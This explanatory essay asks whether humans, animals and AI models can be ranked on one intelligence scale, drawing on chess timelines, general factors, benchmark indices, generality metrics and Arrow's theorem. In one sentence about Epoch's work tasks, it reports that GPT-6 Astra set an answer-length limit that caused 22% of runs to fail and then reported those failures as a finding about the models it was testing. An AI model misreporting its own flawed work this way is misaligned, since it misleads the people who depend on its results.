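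A difficult test can also create an enormous ratio between people's scores. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The questions were too hard to measure differences among the weaker entrants, who were probably much better at mathematics than most people. The ratio of 100 to zero therefore doesn't show how much more able the winner was.

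### How long machines took to pass people

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts tried a different way to measure the human range, by how long AI takes to cross it. If the range is narrow, AI should progress quickly from the level of a poor human player to that of the best. In chess, this took about four decades.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) later estimated that AI took 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best humans. In 1957, what was probably the first complete chess program had an Elo rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. IBM's Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, but one match doesn't establish which player is stronger overall. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. AI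 Impacts couldn't find the source of the 1957 rating, so the start date is less certain than the end date.

The project made similar estimates for other tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human or expert level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
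| Recognising images | | | 3 |

The evidence varies in quality. For draughts, Grace (2020) relied partly on a report that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw a program play, which is weak evidence that the program played well. The start date for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) is also uncertain, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) notes that the comparison for this video game depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

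Image classification is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and then only three to reach that of a trained one, on a task that allows five guesses at a picture's category. This looks much more like Yudkowsky's diagram, which has a long stretch below human level and a narrow human range.

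The human range may look wider in chess than on image tests largely because beginners start at different levels. A chess beginner has only just learnt the rules, so there is almost no weaker way to play. Someone new to an image test has been recognising objects since infancy and only has to learn the categories.

A commenter on Grace's 2015 post pointed out that the best chess players are both intelligent and highly trained, so the gap between them and beginners doesn't measure general intelligence alone. The commenter suggested comparing people with the same amount of training, or none.

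Years are also a poor unit because the time programs took to pass people depended on how fast computers improved, which has no bearing on how much people differ. Grace estimated that each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 33 times between 1957 and 2006, which would account for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of the 2,100 points that programs gained. The 49 years may therefore reflect the pace of hardware progress more than the width of the human range.

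None of these tasks tested chimpanzees, which appear in Yudkowsky's diagram. An experiment from the 1960s comes closer, because monkeys, chimpanzees and people all tried the same odd-one-out problem. Monkeys took 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees took 1,310, children aged four to six took 760 and the best group of humans took 138. The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans, and the chimpanzees needed 550 more than the children. As ratios, the gaps differ much more, at about 5.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. This is evidence against the diagram, but it comes from a single task, and much of the human gap may be due to age.

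### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the evidence

The blogger Scott Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's evidence convincing, and considered several ways to reconcile them in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He thought mutational load could explain why people differ, but not how they could differ nearly as much as a person and a mouse do.

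He also suggested that when people play chess, they use brains that evolved for something else. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game that does a couple of operations per second. Poor chess players may likewise use only a tiny part of their brains' power, while the best have found a way to use much more, and a mouse couldn't build the calculator at all.

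This fits the difference between chess and recognising images, which brains evolved to do. Alexander objected that driving also seems to suit human brains, yet self-driving cars appeared to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best instead of passing them all quickly. But this was only his impression in 2017, and driving involves learnt rules and rare emergencies as well as sight and movement.

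Another possibility was that machines don't spend long at a human level on any one skill. A self-driving car might react faster than any person but handle icy roads worse than almost everyone. Its average would then fall within the human range even if few of its separate skills did. Alexander was surprised that this happened so often. One of his readers had a good answer: people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning.

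Alexander's last suggestion was that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the range of human intelligence is immense. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years but need another 45 to match Einstein. This would explain the chess results, but only because of the numbers Alexander chose.

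Even with real measurements, which gap between species is larger depends on whether you subtract or divide. Alexander gives encephalisation quotients, which compare brain size with body size, of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division (a factor of 5 against 3). Alexander admitted that he didn't know which method to use.

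He also compared brain volumes. The brains of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' range from 275 to 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains in the sample (450 cubic centimetres) was therefore similar to the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain (550). But Grace puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in people at only about a third, so these gaps are weak evidence about ability.

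Alexander argued that a wide human range is possible by pointing out that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This is true if the difference is measured in tonnes. It is false if sizes are compared as ratios, because an elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while one kind of blue whale weighs far less than ten times as much as another. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the comparison can be used to support either a wide human range or a narrow one.

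### What recent AI adds

Alexander read the diagram as a forecast. If the human range is tiny, AI might match an average person one day and Einstein the next. Language models instead spent years being better than many people at some intellectual tasks and worse than most at others. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparently matching a village idiot to apparently matching Einstein. But his 2008 essay was about the distance between brain designs, and slow progress in AI doesn't show that this distance is large.

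Language models may also have stayed near human level partly because developers train them on human writing, and it is much easier to collect millions of pages by ordinary people than by people like Einstein. A machine that learnt in some other way might not slow down at the same point.

Progress can also be fast. On ARC-AGI-3, the best AI score rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months. This doesn't show that AI crossed the whole human range in that time, because a score near zero on that test isn't the level of the least able human. But it makes the 49 years in chess look even less like a fixed property of human ability.

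Alexander's idea about uneven skills fits language models best. In 2024, some of them could write fluent essays on almost any subject, but they did worse than children aged 6 to 10 at finding food in the Animal-AI arena. Each task has its own human range, and a machine can be above the range for one task while below it for another, so there is no single date at which such machines pass the least able person or the most able. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project prompted by AI Impacts, found that even the date for a single task can be hard to establish, because developers have tested some programs only against experts.

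## Combining many abilities into one score

A machine may beat every person at one task and lose to most children at another. Ranking it against people overall requires combining its scores on both tasks. The same is true of a cat and an autopilot. The scores below are invented and range from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect performance).

| Candidate | Holding a flight path | Hunting | Solving new puzzles |
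|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Autopilot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three dominates another, because each is the best at one of the tasks.

The usual way to get one number is to multiply each task's score by a weight and add the results. The next table shows this for three sets of weights, each listed in the order flying, hunting, puzzles.

| Weights | Human | Cat | Autopilot |
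|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |

With equal weights, the human ranks first and the cat and autopilot tie. With a heavy weight on flying, the autopilot ranks first. A tester might remove the autopilot because it can't learn, and also drop flying. Even then, the cat can still rank above the human, as the last row shows.

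### How much the weights matter

Some of these comparisons are much more fragile than others. If w is the weight on hunting and the three weights add up to 1, the human's lead over the cat is

0.7 − 1.1w

so the cat wins only if hunting gets more than about 64% of the total. Across all possible sets of weights, counted equally, the human comes first in 76% of cases, the cat in 13% and the autopilot in 11%. The cat beats the autopilot in only 54%. The everyday order of human, cat, autopilot appears in about 40%.

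Another approach is to rank one candidate above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights. If "reasonable" means that each task has a weight of at least 0.2, the human ranks above both the cat and the autopilot, but the order of those two depends on the weights. The result is a partial order with the human at the top.

These figures depend on the invented scores and on treating flying as one task. They also assume that 0.1 in hunting is worth as much as 0.1 in flying. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that scores on different tasks almost never share a unit. If the tester counted only rats and the cat's hunting score fell to 0.6, the autopilot would take second place under equal weights, although neither the cat nor the autopilot had changed.

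Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes the combined score zero if any single score is zero. The cat and the autopilot each score zero on at least one task, so the human ranks first whatever the weights, as long as every task has some weight. But if the tester added a task such as staying underwater for an hour, all three would have a combined score of zero.

### The general factor in people

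A single score is easiest to defend when the weights hardly matter, which happens when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The total score on ten tests will then correlate at 0.91 with the total on ten different ones, so the two totals will rank people in much the same order. If each pair correlated at only 0.1, the totals would correlate at 0.53, and the choice of tests would matter a great deal.

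Human test scores are closer to the first case. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In one comparison, general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts how people do at school and at work, as well as their health.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern even if people had no single general ability. If each test draws at random on 50 of 100 small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share about 25 skills and so correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first factor would account for 55% of the variation, well within the range for people.

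Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes them. Psychometric g is enough for someone who only wants to rank people, because it predicts performance on new tests whatever its cause.

But the summary holds only for a population in which the tests correlate. Across the three candidates in the table, flying and hunting correlate at −0.97. Three candidates are far too few for a real analysis, but the negative correlation shows why a general factor found in people can't be applied to cats and autopilots. The evidence for a similar factor across species comes mostly from primates and doesn't cover machines.

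### A general factor in AI models

Language models show the pattern even more strongly than people do. Krakauer treated models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

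Other analyses found a weaker general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes work by Ilić and Gignac in which it accounted for 65.6% of the variance. An earlier analysis of 29 models found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

Benchmark scores probably correlate partly because the models were released at different times. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase with age. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on much the same text and aim at the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their finding general achievement rather than general intelligence.

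Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suspects that models were starting to specialise. This is plausible, but four models are too few to show it, and unrelated benchmarks would often produce a figure about that high by chance.

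A general factor among people and another among models don't put people and models on the same scale. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. After each find, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, so a good player keeps track of which boxes are still worth opening. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures, and with a written record of past moves they averaged 0.98 across all versions. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers also described the boxes in words.

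The people mostly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using what was in the picture. A person and a model could therefore get the same score for different reasons, and what helped one would do little for the other.

### Two models with the same score

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's overall lead came partly from a record score of 170 in mathematics.

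A two-point lead is also too small to rely on. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, so Epoch's own published scores for that model differ by two points.

Epoch also tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. A model's score is the share of a checklist that its work satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were nearly level on the index, both averaged 65%.

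The index can show which model is ahead on benchmarks, but not whether any model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The checklist score is also a composite with hidden choices. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have satisfied the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Keeping it would presumably have raised Fable's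 average.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) builds a composite from a different list, with 206 tasks from 11 fields. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite the model's weakness in software engineering. The testers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and left out others, such as government and real estate. That list makes sense for an investor, but testers with other purposes can reasonably choose different tasks, as Epoch did.

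The formula used to combine scores can matter as much as the tasks. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post mentioned a scoring method that penalises uneven abilities. This method lowers GPT-5's score across ten cognitive domains from 57% to about 24%.

### Generality as a second axis

A single score can't distinguish a specialist from a mediocre all-rounder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore proposed two numbers in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. *Capability* measures how difficult a task a system can solve, and *generality* measures how consistently it solves easier ones. They reasoned that a system that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones must be weak at some kind of task.

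If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves, its capability is

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

and its *spread* is

S = √(2∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, so a system with a smaller spread S is more general. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, three very different systems can have the same capability.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond | 5 | 0 |
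| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 |

Unlike g, these numbers describe an individual. An individual's generality doesn't change when others join the sample, provided the difficulties come from the tasks themselves and not from how many people solve them.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the method on old and new results. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet reached a high capability, but they were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series of the kind they were written for but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. On a set of reward tasks like the ones with Good and Evil, however, Q-learning programs had about the same capability as people and higher generality.

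Capability and generality can also be almost independent. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the two had a correlation of 0.03, and about 13% of them did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

A single number would be enough to rank systems if they were all perfectly general. The more capable of any two would solve every task that the other solves, so capability alone would put them in a total order. The further systems are from perfect generality, the less can be inferred from a capability score about which tasks they can do.

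The comparison between the cat and the autopilot depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest measuring it by the resources a task requires, such as memory or computation. By that standard, holding an altitude is one of the easiest tasks, since a basic controller needs little more than a multiplication, and the cat's failure at it would count against the cat's generality. If the tester instead rated tasks by how hard cats find them, the autopilot would appear to solve one extremely difficult problem and fail all the easy ones.

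Scoring capability and generality separately also leaves some pairs unranked. A capable specialist scores higher on capability and a modest all-rounder on generality, so someone has to decide how much capability a point of generality is worth. Ranking by generality alone would be absurd, because the formula gives infinite generality to a stone, which solves every task up to difficulty zero and none beyond.

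### Letting the tasks vote

A tester could try to avoid weights by counting each task as one vote. In the invented table, flying ranks the candidates autopilot, human, cat. Hunting ranks them cat, human, autopilot, and puzzles rank them human, cat, autopilot. The human beats both the cat and the autopilot by two votes to one, and the cat beats the autopilot by the same margin, which gives the everyday ranking of human, cat, autopilot.

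The ranking changes with the list of abilities. If altitude, heading and speed each count as one vote, the autopilot gets three of the five votes and ranks above both the human and the cat.

Majority voting can even fail to produce a ranking. For example, we could replace hunting with righting oneself after being tipped over in the dark. If the cat is best at this, the autopilot second and the human last, then each of the three loses to one of the others. The human beats the cat at flying and puzzles, the cat beats the autopilot at puzzles and righting, and the autopilot beats the human at flying and righting.

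The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem goes beyond majority voting. Two conditions seem reasonable for any voting method. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result should rank that candidate higher. Whether the human finishes above the cat should depend only on how the voters rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, a method that always gives a consistent ranking can meet both conditions only if one voter decides everything. When the voters are tasks, that means ranking every candidate by a single task.

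The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums, because they use the sizes of the scores and not just their order. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to universal intelligence, which adds up rewards across environments. The drawback is that someone has to choose the weights.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Samuel Allen Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it. Letting a single environment decide the ranking would be a bad idea, because a system that blindly replayed another's successful moves would score just as well there. But Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out better methods when there are infinitely many voters.

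Alexander's method uses an *ultrafilter*, which is a way of declaring which sets of environments are big enough to win an election. It follows four rules:

1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
3. The environments that two winning sets have in common form a winning set.
4. For any set of environments, either that set wins or all the remaining environments do.

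An agent ranks above another if the environments in which it earns more form a winning set. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because if A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and the third rule makes that overlap a winning set. The fourth rule ensures that any two agents are either ranked or tied, so the ranking is a total order.

With three tasks, the same rules make one task determine the overall ranking. Either flying determines it alone, or hunting and puzzles determine it together. In the second case, either hunting determines it alone, or flying and puzzles also determine it together. If both pairs determine the ranking, then puzzles determine it alone, because they are the only task in both pairs.

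With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters under which no single environment determines the ranking. Mathematicians can prove this but can't construct an example. Under such an ultrafilter, results from any finite number of environments don't affect the ranking, so even a million tests of a cat and an autopilot would not by themselves settle which ranked higher. If each did better than the other in infinitely many environments, the cat would rank higher under some ultrafilters and the autopilot under others.

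The size of a win makes no difference either. An agent that earns 10,000 more than its rival in an environment gets the same vote as one that earns 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant doesn't change the task. He also says his method doesn't really suit humans, because it assumes that agents stay the same from one environment to the next. The method shows that agents can be ranked consistently without a dictator, but it gives no reason to prefer one such ranking to another.

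### The case against a single line

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that any choice of this kind would be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which makes it a matter of degree. But there are many goals and environments, and they see no correct way to sort these into types and weigh one type against another. If one model gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different result.

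Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. People do well only in a narrow range of places, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server can't run in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for coping badly in the ocean. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard.

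In their terms, human intelligence is *familiar* and AI is likely to be *strange*. A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, even within one subject. Its mistakes are therefore limited evidence that it lacks general intelligence. An image program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Success is equally limited as evidence. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people.

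Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. His claim is hard to reconcile with a factor that accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. But their argument doesn't need his claim, because correlations among people don't determine how to weigh a cat's skills against an autopilot's.

The argument works well against precise scores but less well against rankings. Model X and Model Y could differ on every number and still both rank a human as more intelligent than a cat. In the invented table, they would have to differ enormously on hunting before that order changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make one such comparison, describing chess machines and self-driving vehicles as narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The same is surely true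 of an altitude-hold autopilot.

### Graphs with AI and humans on one scale

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, makes a similar case from experience. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, yet the model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. No human has ever had that mixture of abilities, and the author doubted that any upbringing could produce it, so such a model has no sensible place on a graph with a single axis.

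The example is now outdated. One commenter gave the task to OpenAI's o3, which wrote exactly 269 words. Another argued that the test was unfair because language models produce text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The commenter compared the request to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T.

The author replied that the problem was how sharply a model's abilities drop off between related tasks, and that the particular failure didn't matter. If AI were ten times worse than people at everything, one axis would be enough to compare them, but a model that matches experts at one task and is useless at a closely related one doesn't fit on a single axis.

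By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, according to *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). It still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but these gaps were harder to describe because they no longer came from simple errors.

Animals raise the same difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post bet that a chimpanzee would beat even an athletic man at choosing a route through the trees, and asked where to rank bees, which can reportedly count to four or five.

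### What the replies restore

Some people who use such scales accept most of this. Yudkowsky, whose diagram runs from a mouse to Einstein and beyond, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. A page on the book's website, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, answers no, but argues that large gaps in intelligence can still be real. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity, yet there is "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". A similar gap could open between people and a future AI that still had weaknesses.

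This seems right about humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee may be better at picking a route through branches, but only a very lopsided list of tasks would let that outweigh everything people do better. The page's evidence, that human intelligence put people on the moon, is less direct. The moon landing took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, so it shows what people can do together more than what one person can do alone.

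The reply restores the comparison between two candidates that are very far apart, without needing or supplying a scale. Knowing that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees doesn't tell us how to order bees and lizards. It doesn't help us rank the cat and the autopilot either, because they have no list of shared tasks on which one nearly always wins.

Several LessWrong commenters defended the graphs as a rough picture of a trend. One accepted that a single number is of little use for describing current models, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. The period when AI is better at some things and worse at others would then hardly show on a graph that covers decades. The post's author still thought one dimension would describe the change poorly, even if it happened that fast.

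The commenters are right that a system worse than people at almost everything ranks below them, and one better at almost everything ranks above them, under nearly any weighting. Krakauer's results, in which scores on different benchmarks rose together, also give some support to a rough order among successive models, at least up to early 2024. When one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, the order depends on which tasks are chosen, as it does for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

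The trend also doesn't help rank a cat against an altitude-hold autopilot, because neither is becoming better than the other at almost everything. An engineer could keep adding abilities to the autopilot until it beat the cat on any reasonable list of them, but it would then be a different machine. The order of the two as they are still depends on how much flying counts.
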